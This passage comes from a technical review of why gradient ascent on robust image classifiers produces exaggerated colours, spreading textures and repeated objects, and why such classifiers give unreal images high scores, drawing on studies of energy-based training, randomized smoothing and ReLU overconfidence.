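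Random noise can have some of the same effect. Zhu and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on images with strong noise added, and it could generate recognisable cars, birds and ships. With weak noise, the objects were hard to recognise. The researchers describe noise as a blind attack that sometimes produces, by chance, a high-energy image close to a real one.

Zhu and colleagues also plotted the gradients of $E(x,y)$ and $E(x)$ while a robust classifier generated CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images. The gradient of $E(x,y)$ was clearly larger at first, but the two became much closer in size as generation proceeded. They take this as a sign that $E(x,y)$ mainly drives the generation. The softmax formula gives a simpler explanation. The gradient of $E(x)$ is the probability-weighted average of the gradients of all the class energies, so as the target probability nears 1, this average approaches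 the gradient of $E(x,y)$. The difference between them, which is the gradient of the cross-entropy, then approaches zero. The plots fit the gradual onset of saturation, but any classifier that becomes certain would produce the same convergence, so they do not show that $E(x)$ damages the image.

Zhu and colleagues base that claim on twenty images of ships, all generated with the same robust classifier. They made ten by following the full cross-entropy and ten by following $E(x,y)$ alone, and judged the second set better. They suggest that $E(x)$, which training leaves poorly controlled, adds noise unrelated to the label.

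Their procedure allows for another explanation. It is a form of Langevin dynamics, which takes a plain gradient step and then adds a little random noise to the image:

$$x' = x - \tfrac{\eta}{2}\nabla_x E(x,y) + \sqrt{\eta}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\eta$ sets the step size and $\epsilon$ is fresh Gaussian noise. The cross-entropy version replaces $E(x,y)$ with $E(x,y) - E(x)$. Once that version saturates, its gradient term almost vanishes but the noise stays the same size, so each further step mostly adds noise. The version with $E(x,y)$ alone keeps a gradient that can counteract the noise. This difference may explain its better ship images more than any harm done by $E(x)$ does.

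### Joint energy adversarial training

Zhu and colleagues then trained a classifier using $E(x,y)$. Their method, Joint Energy Adversarial Training (JEAT), differs from ordinary adversarial training in three ways.

1. The attacker finds perturbed images by raising $E(x,y)$ instead of the cross-entropy. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network this attack was just as damaging, cutting accuracy from 94.39% to 0.11%, compared with 0.12% for the usual one.
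2. The trainer adds a term for the likelihood of the image itself. To compute it, the trainer generates images from the current model, then adjusts the weights to raise the energy of these images and lower the energy of the perturbed training images.
3. Image generation follows $E(x,y)$ alone, with added noise.

The table compares CIFAR-10 results. The last column gives the joint Fisher score, which measures how well the model's energy gradients match those of the true distribution at real images. A lower score means a closer match.

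| Training | IS (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) | Joint Fisher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 7.50 | 60.90 | 2.83 |
| Joint energy-based model | 8.66 | 38.40 | 0.330 |
| JEAT | 8.80 | 38.24 | 0.023 |

JEAT is clearly better than ordinary adversarial training on all three measures, but the gain can't be attributed to the change of score, because the training changed too. The training seems to matter more, since the joint energy-based model in the middle row, which includes the likelihood term but no adversarial training, achieves 89% of the improvement in IS and 99% of the improvement in FID. The baseline IS also equals the 7.5 that Santurkar and colleagues published for their own CIFAR-10 network. If Zhu and colleagues took the number from there, JEAT and the baseline also differ in architecture and in how their images were made.

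An intermediate version, PreJEAT, keeps the new attack and the new generation rule but trains with ordinary cross-entropy. Measurements from it would have helped separate these effects, but Zhu and colleagues show only its images. They found these better than the ordinary robust classifier's images, but not smooth enough.

Zhu and colleagues took a real image, changed it along two random directions, and mapped $E(x,y)$ in the plane between them. For an ordinary classifier, the lowest energy was well away from the real image. For a robust classifier it was slightly off, and for JEAT it was at the image itself. When they started generation from a real image, JEAT returned an almost identical picture. JEAT's energy therefore let the process settle at a real photograph, which a plain logit doesn't do. However, the maps cover only two of the 3,072 directions in which a CIFAR-10 image can move,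 and the joint Fisher score is an average over real images. Neither measures the energy of images that the ascent has already carried far away.

### Better pictures, or only more optimisation?

Switching from the log-probability to the logit changes the direction of the steps, because the other classes' logits no longer affect the gradient. With plain steps, it also changes how far the image goes. In the ten-class example, a plain ascent on the log-probability has a lead of about 7.5 after 1,000 steps and 9.9 after 10,000. Saturation acts there as an unintended stopping rule. It comes too early if the picture would have kept improving, but it limits the damage if the picture was already getting worse, and switching to the logit removes that limit.

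Attack research gives some reason to think that steps beyond saturation can add something real. *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024) notes that the logit loss improved transfer to other networks in runs of around 300 steps. Steps that only exploited quirks of the first network would not have affected a second one. Zhao and colleagues also observed that the perturbations showed features of the target class. But the attacks kept the perturbations small, and agreement between two classifiers is weak evidence of realism, since both may respond to the same exaggerated feature.

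A cleaner test would use one robust classifier and the same seeds, raise each score in turn with normalised steps, and compare FID when the images had moved equally far. Kaur and colleagues, who preferred logits, came close to this test because they set the same distance limit for both scores, but they judged the pictures by eye. Zhu and colleagues do not report how far their ship images moved or measure quality as generation continued, so their pictures do not show how much of the benefit came from a better direction and how much from a longer run.

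## Why do colours and textures become exaggerated and object parts repeat?

Once an image looks like its target class, further steps keep changing it to raise the score. Addepalli, Tamboli and colleagues (2020), in *Saliency-driven Class Impressions for Feature Visualization of Deep Neural Networks*, write that a class's logit can be raised by strengthening the class's features within a small group of pixels or by adding those features to more pixels. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, found that a single step often does both. A step towards "ostrich" intensifies the colours of ostriches already in the picture and also draws fragments of new ones.

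Stronger features can appear as exaggerated colour, and features in more places appear as texture covering the background or as extra heads, ears and whole animals. Most experiments on these artefacts used standard networks, often with regularisers, so their results may not fully apply to robust classifiers.

### Exaggerated colour

Nguyen and colleagues list unnatural colour among the main faults of images made by ascent. In the earlier work they examined, the backgrounds had much the same colours for every class. Santurkar and colleagues found that using a robust network to translate a photograph from one class to another changed the colours, textures and stripes most closely tied to the two classes.

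The range of pixel values limits how extreme a colour can become. Each pixel has three values between 0 and 1, and once all three reach either limit, the pixel is black, white, red, green, blue, cyan, magenta or yellow. A mid-grey ImageNet-size picture has to move a distance of 194 before every pixel is one of these colours, so 60 steps of length 1 would be far too few and 500 would be more than enough.

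However, gradients can concentrate on a few parts of a picture. Santurkar and colleagues used a budget of 40 for ImageNet generation, which would let an ascent push 6,400 mid-grey values, about 4% of the total, to their minimum or maximum while leaving the rest unchanged. Small areas can therefore become garish even when the budget is fairly tight.

Pixel values will keep moving towards their limits only if the score keeps rising. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) suggests that extreme values need not spoil a robust network's answer. (A CNN, or convolutional neural network, applies the same small filters at every position in an image.) Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen compared robust and standard versions of three ImageNet networks, using photographs that both versions classified correctly. When the photographs were reduced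 to pure black and white, without greys, the robust ResNet-50 still classified 54% of them correctly, compared with 17% for the standard one. *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that pushing pixel values towards 0 or 1 wipes out most texture but sharpens edges and preserves most of the shape, which is a likely reason for the robust network's better result. However, these tests measured accuracy on altered photographs and did not follow the score during an ascent.

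The direction in which a colour moves depends on the class and its rivals. If a network separates oranges from apples partly by hue, ascent towards "orange" moves the hue away from that of apples, and it may not stop at the hue of an average orange. Several examples fit this account:

- Among the high-confidence images that Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced with an evolutionary algorithm, the one for "starfish" contains the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, but no recognisable animal.
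- Traffic lights have grey, yellow or black housings, depending on the country. When the researchers behind *Physical world assistive signals for deep neural network classifiers* (2021) optimised surface patterns to help ImageNet networks recognise objects, the results for traffic lights pointed to black as the preferred colour.
- In the robust network that seemed to associate horses with blue sky, the colour that separated horses from zebras belonged to the background.

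None of these experiments changed colour alone on a robust network and measured the effect on the score, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found that a standard ResNet-50 kept 92% of its accuracy when they removed all colour from the pictures. This seems to count against the explanation, but accuracy falls only when an answer changes. Ascent follows any increase in score, however small, so it can exaggerate a colour that rarely decides the answer.

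Robust training may also make colour more important. Chen and colleagues labelled each channel (the output of one filter across the image) with whichever of about 1,400 concepts best matched where it was active. The robust GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network, had 102% more colour detectors and 34% more texture detectors than the standard one, but 20% fewer detectors of whole objects and 26% fewer of parts. These counts don't show how much each channel contributes to a class score.

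Some of the odd colours come from the starting image. Bell peppers can be red, green or yellow, and maximising the score from random noise may produce pieces of several kinds in one picture. Nguyen and colleagues sorted the training images of each class into ten groups and started each run from the average of 15 similar images. The colours became more natural, with a red pepper in one picture and a green one in another. Santurkar and colleagues, who drew their starting images from a single Gaussian for each class, suggest that a mixture of Gaussians would represent the varieties within a class better.

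### Texture in the background

When an image has too much texture, the animal's fur, scales or stripes continue past its outline into areas where a photograph would show sky or grass. The proposed explanation is that local evidence for a class raises the class's score wherever it appears in the image.

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a classifier for which this is true by design. Their BagNet computes 2,048 features for each small square patch of a picture and turns them into evidence for every class. It then averages the evidence over all patches to obtain the logits. A patch of fur therefore adds the same amount to the "dog" logit wherever it appears in the picture.

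With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, about 2% of the picture's area, BagNet ranked the correct class among its top five for 87.6% of ImageNet test images. Even with patches of 17 × 17 pixels, it did so for 80.5%, which matches AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. Brendel and Bethge also replaced the evidence from each patch with a 1 if it exceeded a threshold and a 0 otherwise. At some thresholds, accuracy stayed within 3 to 4% of its normal value. Counting the patches that contain evidence for each class is therefore nearly enough to recognise ordinary photographs.

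Other networks can combine distant parts of a picture in more complicated ways, but some behave much like BagNet. VGG-16 classified 90.1% of a set of photographs correctly, and 79.4% after Brendel and Bethge turned them into textures that kept the local patterns but scrambled their arrangement. Their texture method does not work with ResNets, so this result is weak evidence about the ResNet-50 networks used in most work on robust ascent.

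For several years, researchers commonly held that ImageNet networks rely more on texture than on shape. The main evidence was a test Geirhos and colleagues published in 2019, which used pictures with the shape of one class and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Standard networks usually labelled that picture "elephant", while people usually labelled it "cat".

Burgert and colleagues dispute this interpretation because the elephant skin in such pictures also covered the background. They argue that this gave the texture an unfair advantage, since a convolutional network adds up local evidence across the picture. If they are right, the test relied on the same effect that makes texture spread during ascent. They base their argument on the design of the pictures and did not repeat the test with the texture confined to the object.

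Instead, they removed one kind of information at a time from 800 photographs in 16 categories. Without fine texture, a standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy. When they cut each picture into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which breaks up small shapes, the network kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. So the local evidence such a network relies on most is probably small pieces of shape, such as an eye or the edge of an ear. An ascent that spreads local evidence would then add loose body parts as well as fur.

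Robust networks behave differently in these tests. The table gives percentages from Chen and colleagues, first for the standard network and then for the robust one. The first row covers only pictures that a network assigned to one of the two classes they combined. The other rows cover photographs that both networks classified correctly before the change.

| Test | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
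|---|---|---|---|
| Chose shape over texture | 26 / 65 | 25 / 66 | 22 / 70 |
| Correct after scrambling | 35 / 17 | 50 / 31 | 58 / 34 |
| Correct in pure black and white | 20 / 35 | 43 / 45 | 17 / 54 |

The robust networks usually classified by shape, and scrambling reduced their accuracy more than it did for standard networks. This should make an ascent less likely to cover the whole picture with formless texture. However, the robust ResNet-50 still recognised a third of the scrambled photographs, so it too can classify an image from local evidence alone.

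A preference for shape also doesn't guarantee that a network responds to how the parts fit together. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested this with pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square tiles. For example, the tiles form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. A network scores a point only if it recognises both, which it can't do from the individual tiles. Adversarial training with larger budgets strengthened the preference for shape over texture but did not improve the score on these pairs. A robust network may therefore respond to convincing outlines even when they don't form a complete animal.

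Robust training probably changes which textures spread. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) found that robust networks respond to larger structures than standard networks do, and less to fine texture. Chen and colleagues found that robust networks have smoother first-layer filters, and that the robust AlexNet's filters block much of the noise in individual pixels. On such networks, broad stripes and patches should spread more than fine grain.

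### Repeated objects and average pooling

Pictures from standard networks often contain several ostrich heads without bodies, or eyes without faces. Such copies can accumulate as the score rises. When Addepalli and colleagues maximised the score for "Madagascar cat", two cats were clearly visible after 100 steps, three after 200 and four after 500. This is one example from one standard network, and the procedure may have encouraged the copies because it randomly cropped and rotated the picture between steps. Having several cats made it more likely that one would remain in view.

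A common design for the last part of a network offers an explanation. The convolutional layers of a ResNet-50 turn a picture of 224 × 224 pixels into a grid of 7 × 7 cells, each with its own list of features. Global average pooling then averages each feature over the 49 cells, and the last layer computes the logits from these averages. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, pointed out that the order of these operations can be reversed. One can first compute the evidence for a class in each cell and then average it:

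$$z_c(x) = b_c + \frac{1}{49}\sum_{u=1}^{7}\sum_{v=1}^{7} m_c(u,v), \qquad m_c(u,v) = \sum_k w_{c,k}\, f_k(u,v)$$

Here $f_k(u,v)$ is the value of feature $k$ in the cell at row $u$ and column $v$, $w_{c,k}$ is the weight of that feature for class $c$, and $b_c$ is a constant. Zhou and colleagues used the evidence map $m_c$ to find the regions of a picture that support class $c$.

Suppose a dog covers nine cells and each contributes 10 to the sum for "dog". The other 40 cells contribute nothing. The dog adds 90/49, or about 1.8, to the logit. Four such dogs cover 36 cells and add 360/49, or about 7.3. If the other logits stay the same, the three extra dogs multiply the odds of "dog" by about 250. To get the same gain from a single dog, each of its nine cells would have to contribute 40 instead of 10.

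The Euclidean norm also makes copying an object a relatively small change. Suppose that drawing one dog on an empty background moves the image by a distance $d$. Drawing four dogs in separate places moves it by only $2d$, because the squared distances add up. If evidence grew in proportion to the size of the change, making one dog four times as strong would yield the same score but move the image by $4d$. The true advantage could be smaller or larger, because evidence isn't proportional to the change and the classifier may respond only weakly at first to changes in the empty background.

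The class labels also don't discourage copying. A photograph of four dogs is a correct example of "dog", so training only on labels provides no general reason for the score to fall when a second dog appears. Even a network that checked the arrangement of body parts could give four complete dogs a high score, though it should give a row of detached ears a lower one.

### Tests of the explanation

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* tests most directly whether repeating a pattern raises the score. Many of its evolved images repeat one pattern, but the method used to draw them tends to produce repetition anyway. The researchers therefore removed some of the copies by hand, and AlexNet's confidence fell for many images, which shows that the extra copies had raised it.

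The falls in probability were small, but when a probability is close to 1, even a small fall can mean a large change in the logits. For example, a drop from 0.9999 to 0.99 means that the target's logit lead over all other classes combined has shrunk by 4.6.

This test also shows that average pooling can't be the whole explanation. Instead of averaging over the grid, AlexNet ends in fully connected layers, which have separate weights for each position. Nguyen and colleagues also obtained repeated fragments in 2016 with a close variant of AlexNet. Average pooling may still increase how much copying raises the score.

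A better test of pooling would compare two networks that differ only in how they pool. Zhou and colleagues trained two such versions of GoogLeNet. One averaged each feature over the grid, and the other kept only its highest value, so that a copy no stronger than the original adds nothing to the score. The two networks classified photographs about equally well, with error rates of 35.0% and 35.6%. However, they were used to study how well networks locate objects, and Zhou and colleagues did not run an ascent on either.

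Other experiments reduced repetition by limiting where or how often they changed the image. Nguyen and colleagues updated the centre more often than the edges and got far fewer duplicates, though not always a single object. Addepalli and colleagues ran 500 steps to locate the most active region, then redrew the object from there inside a circle whose radius grew from 1 to 150 pixels. They usually got one object. Such limits would reduce copying whatever its cause, so these results do not favour one explanation over another.

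The sum over cells is exact for a network with average pooling, but the example assumes that each dog's contribution stays the same when others appear. Each cell in the last grid of a deep network can depend on most of the picture, so a second dog may raise or lower the evidence in the first dog's cells.

Brendel and Bethge measured how much separate parts of an image interact. They blanked out patches one at a time and then all together, and compared the sum of the individual effects on the logit with the joint effect. In BagNet the sum equals the joint effect as long as the patches are far enough apart, so a picture of five unconnected wheels would give it more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle. VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper networks showed more, so adding up the evidence from separate parts describes a ResNet-50 less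 accurately. These networks were not robust, and blanking out parts of a photograph isn't quite the same as adding new copies of them.

### Randomized smoothing and the solar dishes

The clearest evidence about repetition on robust classifiers comes from Kaur and colleagues, who averaged a network's output over noisy copies of each picture (randomized smoothing) instead of training it adversarially:

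$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\xi)\big]$$

Here $f$ is an ordinary network, called the base network, that returns class probabilities. The noise $\xi$ adds an independent Gaussian value with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. A small change to the picture changes the result little, because the noisy copies of the original and altered pictures largely overlap.

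Unlike adversarial training, smoothing comes with a proof of robustness. If the two highest averaged probabilities are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the predicted class cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_1 = 0.9$ and $p_2 = 0.1$, this distance is about 0.64. A larger $\sigma$ makes the network more robust but less accurate. The average can't be computed exactly, so in practice one estimates it from a limited number of noise samples.

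For their main experiments, Kaur and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet pictures with added noise ($\sigma = 0.5$). They raised the target class's logit, averaged over the noise, and estimated the gradient of this average at each step from 20 noise samples. Each run had 300 steps of size 0.7 and a budget of 40. Since 58 full-length steps are enough to reach the edge of the budget, most of a run could go into rearranging the image.

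They generated whole pictures from Gaussian seeds fitted to each class, as Santurkar and colleagues had done. The results resembled their target classes but often lacked overall coherence. For example, the picture of a solar dish showed several overlapping dishes. Repetition can therefore occur with a robust network even when a budget keeps the image fairly close to its seed.

Kaur and colleagues then varied $\sigma$ while keeping the budget, the number of steps and the step size the same. Each run started from a randomly chosen photograph and targeted a randomly chosen class. The ascent tended to produce one coherent object with $\sigma = 1.00$ and to scatter features of the class across the picture with $\sigma = 0.25$.

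Kaur and colleagues also found that increasing the number of noise samples from 20 to as many as 75 made little visible difference. With only one sample, the pictures looked less developed, and a terrier had fewer ears than it did with many samples. Adversarial training of the smoothed network did not noticeably change the quality. They judged all of this by eye and did not count objects or parts.

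Changing $\sigma$ is an intervention on the classifier and gives good evidence that repetition depends on the kind and degree of robustness, but it does not reveal the mechanism. Stronger noise may make small, separate features harder to detect. If an ascent divides a budget of 40 equally among 16 separate parts, each part receives a change of length 10. For an ideal detector of one part, this change is 40 times the noise level at $\sigma = 0.25$ but only 10 times at $\sigma = 1.00$. Noise would obscure one large change less than many small ones, which would favour a single object.

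The base network may also learn different features when trained with different amounts of noise. The usual recipe trains it with the same amount of noise it will later receive, so changing $\sigma$ alters both the network and the ascent. Testing one base network at several noise levels would help separate the two effects. Average pooling alone cannot explain the difference, because a ResNet-50 averages over its grid at every noise level. How much a copy adds to the score must also depend on what the cells have learnt to detect.

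## Why does a robust classifier score unreal images so highly?

Training teaches a classifier to tell its classes apart, which doesn't require it to tell photographs from pictures that no camera would take. Bayes' rule shows that even a perfect classifier can give a very unlikely image a higher score than a typical one. Adversarial training changes how the score behaves near photographs, but it may or may not help once an ascent has moved the image far from them.

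### What a class probability leaves out

Let $p(x \mid y)$ be the density of the image $x$ among images of class $y$, which is high if the class contains many pictures like $x$. Let $p(y)$ be the share of all images that belong to the class. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of the class for a given image:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_k p(x \mid k)\,p(k)}$$

The class probability depends only on how common an image is in each class relative to the others. If the image were a thousand times rarer in every class, that factor would cancel and the probability would stay the same.

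Suppose there are two equally common classes, dogs and cats. One picture has a density of $10^{-3}$ among dogs and $4 \times 10^{-4}$ among cats, so its probability of being a dog is 0.71. Another has densities of $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-15}$, respectively. It is a million times rarer among dogs than the first picture, but so much rarer among cats that its probability of being a dog is 0.999999. Maximising this probability therefore leads away from the typical dog picture and towards the rare one.

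Even the best possible classifier's score can rise without limit, as a one-dimensional example shows. Let each "image" be a single number $x$, normally distributed with standard deviation 1 around $+1$ for dogs and around $-1$ for cats. The log-odds of "dog" are then exactly $2x$, which keeps rising as $x$ increases. The most typical dog, at $x = 1$, has a "dog" probability of 0.88. At $x = 10$ the probability is 0.999999998, although dogs are about $4 \times 10^{17}$ times less common there than at $x = 1$.

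Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, give the gradient of this ideal score for equally common classes:

$$\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid y) - \sum_j p(j \mid x)\, \nabla_x \log p(x \mid j)$$

The first term points towards more typical members of the class, while the second points away from typical members of every class, including the target. In the one-dimensional example, the first term pulls $x$ back once it has passed 1, but the second pushes it outwards more strongly, and the sum is always positive.

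In terms of a classifier's energies, the second term pushes $E(x)$ higher. Zhu and colleagues removed this term by following the logit alone. In *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) instead reverse its sign, so that the ascent also raises the classifier's estimate of $p(x)$, the density of the image whatever its class, and they report better images with this change.

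If the logits were equal to the log-densities, ascent on the "dog" logit would stop at $x = 1$. Training doesn't guarantee this, because adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves the cross-entropy unchanged. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* cites Srinivas and Fleuret (2021), who showed that a standard classifier's gradients can be altered arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. The paper argues that robust classifiers resist this, because the attacks used in adversarial training depend on the gradients. That is reasonable for the gradient of the log-probability near training images, but a shift common to all the logits also cancels out of the adversarial loss, so it can still change the gradient of a single logit.

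Srinivas and colleagues note that if real images occupy only a thin region of pixel space, every $p(x \mid y)$ is zero outside that region, so Bayes' rule leaves $p(y \mid x)$ undefined there. A network's output there depends on its architecture and on how it extrapolates from its training.

### Confidence far from the data

Most image networks, including ResNet-50, use ReLUs, units that pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides its input space into finitely many regions and is linear, up to a constant, within each. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved what follows when one multiplies an input by an ever larger number:

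1. The input moves along a straight line from the origin. Since the regions are convex and finite in number, the line eventually enters one that it never leaves.
2. In that region every logit changes at a constant rate. Unless two rates are equal, the logit that grows fastest pulls ahead of the others without limit.
3. The softmax turns this growing lead into a probability that approaches 1.

The result holds for almost every starting input and nearly every trained network, robust or not, but it depends on the architecture. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, whose outputs fade with distance from the training data, assign nearly equal probabilities to all classes for inputs far from that data.

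Images cannot move away for ever, because pixel values stay between 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to images. They tested the bounded case separately by multiplying images of uniform noise until a standard network was 99.9% confident of some class, then clipping the pixel values to between 0 and 1. On CIFAR-10, the network was still over 95% confident for 99.9% of the clipped images. On three other datasets, the share was between 98.7% and 99.9%. However, these are unusual images, mostly white with coloured specks. The median factor for CIFAR-10 was 8.1, and multiplying uniform noise by 8.1 and then clipping it sets about 88% of the pixel values to 1.

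Different training removed much of this confidence. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data, searched close to each one for the point where the network was most confident, and trained the network to give every class equal probability there. The share of overconfident clipped images fell to 3.4% on CIFAR-10, with no loss of accuracy on photographs, but was still 50% on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. High confidence in unreal images is therefore not inevitable inside the cube. It appears where training has never penalised it, and a long ascent moves images towards those places.

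### The images that score above 90%

In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues measured how varied a network's high-scoring images are. They defined a class's perceptual manifold as all images in the cube that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9. They sampled it by running ascent from uniform noise on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, from a standard one to some of the most robust available, and collected up to a million images per estimate.

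Their main measure is the participation ratio, which counts the directions in which the samples vary appreciably:

$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along their $j$-th principal direction. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, $d$ is 10.

For real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class, the ratio is about 10. For the standard network's high-scoring images, it is about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. The ratio falls as robustness rises, but it still averages about 250 for the most robust networks. The table gives results for four of the networks. Robust accuracy is the share of test images a network still classifies correctly when an attacker may change every pixel value by up to 8/255.

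| Robust accuracy | Classes with recognisable samples | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | about 3,060 (average over classes) |
| 43% | none | 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) |
| 60% | horse, dog | 289, 307 |
| 71% | deer, dog, horse | 80, 133, 140 |

Only the classes with the lowest ratios on the most robust networks gave recognisable samples. Salvatore and colleagues call the gap between networks and people "exponential misalignment", because the volume of a set typically grows exponentially with its dimension.

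They also use the gap to explain why small attacks succeed. The expected squared distance from a random point to a randomly placed flat surface of dimension $d$ is $(D-d)/6$. For CIFAR-10 images, this is about 510 when $d$ is 10 and only 2 when $d$ is 3,060. Their model has a further term because its surface is a finite ellipsoid. The measured squared distances also fall, from about 600 for the sets with the lowest ratios to nearly zero for those with the highest.

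Even on robust networks, the high-scoring images also differ from photographs in their principal directions of variation, which match those of photographs barely better than chance. In photographs, fine detail carries much less power than coarse structure. Samples from standard networks have about equal power at every scale, like noise, and those from robust networks fall between noise and photographs. All the samples have more total power than photographs, which means stronger contrasts. Salvatore and colleagues attribute this partly to the cube, most of whose volume lies near its corners, and partly to the ascent, which pushes features to extremes.

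The same trends held for nine ImageNet classes at a threshold of 0.8. A standard ResNet-50 had a ratio of more than 130,000, compared with about 20 for photographs. Samples from highly robust networks showed distinct textures, patches of consistent colour and parts of objects, much like the fragments that appear in longer runs. With CLIP, even when the target was a string of random letters, the high-scoring images varied in as many directions as those for "a photo of a bedroom".

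The scores that robust networks give real photographs connect these results with Bayes' rule. Robust networks typically give the real test images they classify correctly a probability of only 60 to 70%, whereas standard networks often give them at least 95%. An image that scores 90% on a robust network therefore already scores higher than a photograph usually does. The target's lead over all other classes combined, measured in log-odds, has risen from about 0.6 to 2.2.

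### Samples that start as noise

The participation ratio describes the samples that a search found, not the whole set of images that score above 0.9. If the probability changes continuously with the image, any image close enough to one in this set also belongs to it, so the set has the full dimension of the cube for both robust and standard networks.

On the standard network, the ratio also mostly reflects the starting noise, because the ascent hardly changed the images. A million unaltered images of uniform noise would have a ratio of about 3,063. The small size of the change is still good evidence that a high-scoring image lies very close to almost any noise image, but it gives little idea of what the highest-scoring images look like.

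On the most robust networks, the images did move a long way. Their squared distance of 600 is a distance of about 24, compared with the limit of 30 that Santurkar and colleagues set for generating CIFAR-10 images. But Salvatore and colleagues stopped each run as soon as it passed the threshold, at the near edge of the high-scoring set. More steps might have turned an unrecognisable image into a recognisable dog, or a recognisable dog into a caricature.

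The starting point also matters. Unlike the class-shaped seeds used in 2019, uniform noise has no spatial structure, and any noise that survives the ascent makes the result harder to recognise. Salvatore and colleagues repeated their procedure with "truck" as the target, starting from photographs of other classes. The distances were slightly shorter than from noise and ranked the networks in much the same way, but this check did not assess the images' appearance.

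In addition, the CIFAR-10 networks were trained to be robust to image changes limited at each pixel ($\ell_\infty$), whereas most work on generating images uses networks trained with a Euclidean limit on the whole change. This choice can greatly affect image quality. In *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*, Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024) generated CIFAR-10 images using networks trained with each limit. For one training method, FID was 97.4 with the $\ell_\infty$ limit and 30.7 with the Euclidean one.

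Finally, a fixed threshold of 0.9 is stricter for robust networks than for standard ones. A standard network scores most photographs above 0.9, while a robust network usually scores them below it. Part of the drop in the ratio may therefore come from this difference. In two cases, both on robust networks, the ascent never reached 0.9. The classes were dog and horse, which have some of the lowest ratios. A threshold based on each network's usual score on photographs would make the comparison fairer.

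The finding that samples become more recognisable as networks become more robust still holds. But the experiment tests whether ascent from noise reaches a real-looking image, not whether that image would still look real after hundreds more steps.

### Energies of attacked images

Another way to judge unreal images is by how likely they are under the classifier itself. Zhu and colleagues showed that the cross-entropy loss equals $E(x,y) - E(x)$, where a low $E(x)$ means the image is likely under the model. An untargeted attack, which only tries to make the classifier choose a wrong label, raises this difference and so tends to lower $E(x)$. A targeted attack lowers the difference for a chosen label and so tends to raise $E(x)$. Long ascent on the log-probability is a targeted attack without the small limit on how much the image can change.

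Mirza and colleagues measured these energies for nine attacks on CIFAR-10 test images. The standard untargeted attack lowered $E(x)$ so much that the energies of the attacked images hardly overlapped with those of the originals, making the attacked images more likely than real photographs by the network's estimate. A strong targeted attack raised $E(x)$, which made the images less likely than real photographs.

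The untargeted result is a reason not to trust the estimate. Altering photographs to fool the network does not make them more realistic, yet it lowered their energy far below that of the originals. For the same reason, reversing the sign of the $p(x)$ term, as Wang and colleagues do, could in principle steer an ascent towards other unreal images.

The targeted result agrees with the Bayes argument, but it may depend on how far the attack goes. $E(x)$ is roughly the negative of the largest logit. Suppose a photograph of a cat has logits of 10 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", which gives an energy of about $-10$. Halfway to "dog", with both logits at 5, the energy is $-5.7$. Once "dog" reaches 10 and "cat" falls to 0, it is about $-10$ again. A small targeted attack may end near the halfway point, where the energy is high, while a long ascent continues past it. Mirza and colleagues ran these attacks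 on a standard network, mostly with the usual limit of 8/255, so their measurements don't show what happens later in a long ascent on a robust network.

They also compared eight adversarially trained networks with robust accuracies from 49% to 71%. The more robust the network, the closer a photograph's energy was to that of its attacked version. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, where the average difference was 10.2 for a standard network and 1.5 for an adversarially trained one.

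Jiang and colleagues then plotted the energies of images that the models had generated. These overlapped less with the energies of photographs in adversarially trained networks than in joint energy-based models, whose training includes generated images. Yet one of the joint energy-based models classified only 7% of attacked images correctly, compared with 55% for the adversarially trained network. A model can therefore match the energies of generated and real images more closely but be much worse at resisting attacks.

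### Too much robustness

If robustness made gradients more meaningful without limit, the best remedy would be to train with ever larger attacks. Srinivas and colleagues explain why this fails. They divide small random changes $u$ to an image into a part that stays within the data manifold and a part $u_{\text{off}}$ that leads off it. A classifier output $f$ is relatively robust off the manifold if the second part accounts for only a small share $\rho$ of the effect:

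$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\big(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\big(f(x+u)-f(x)\big)^2} \le \rho$$

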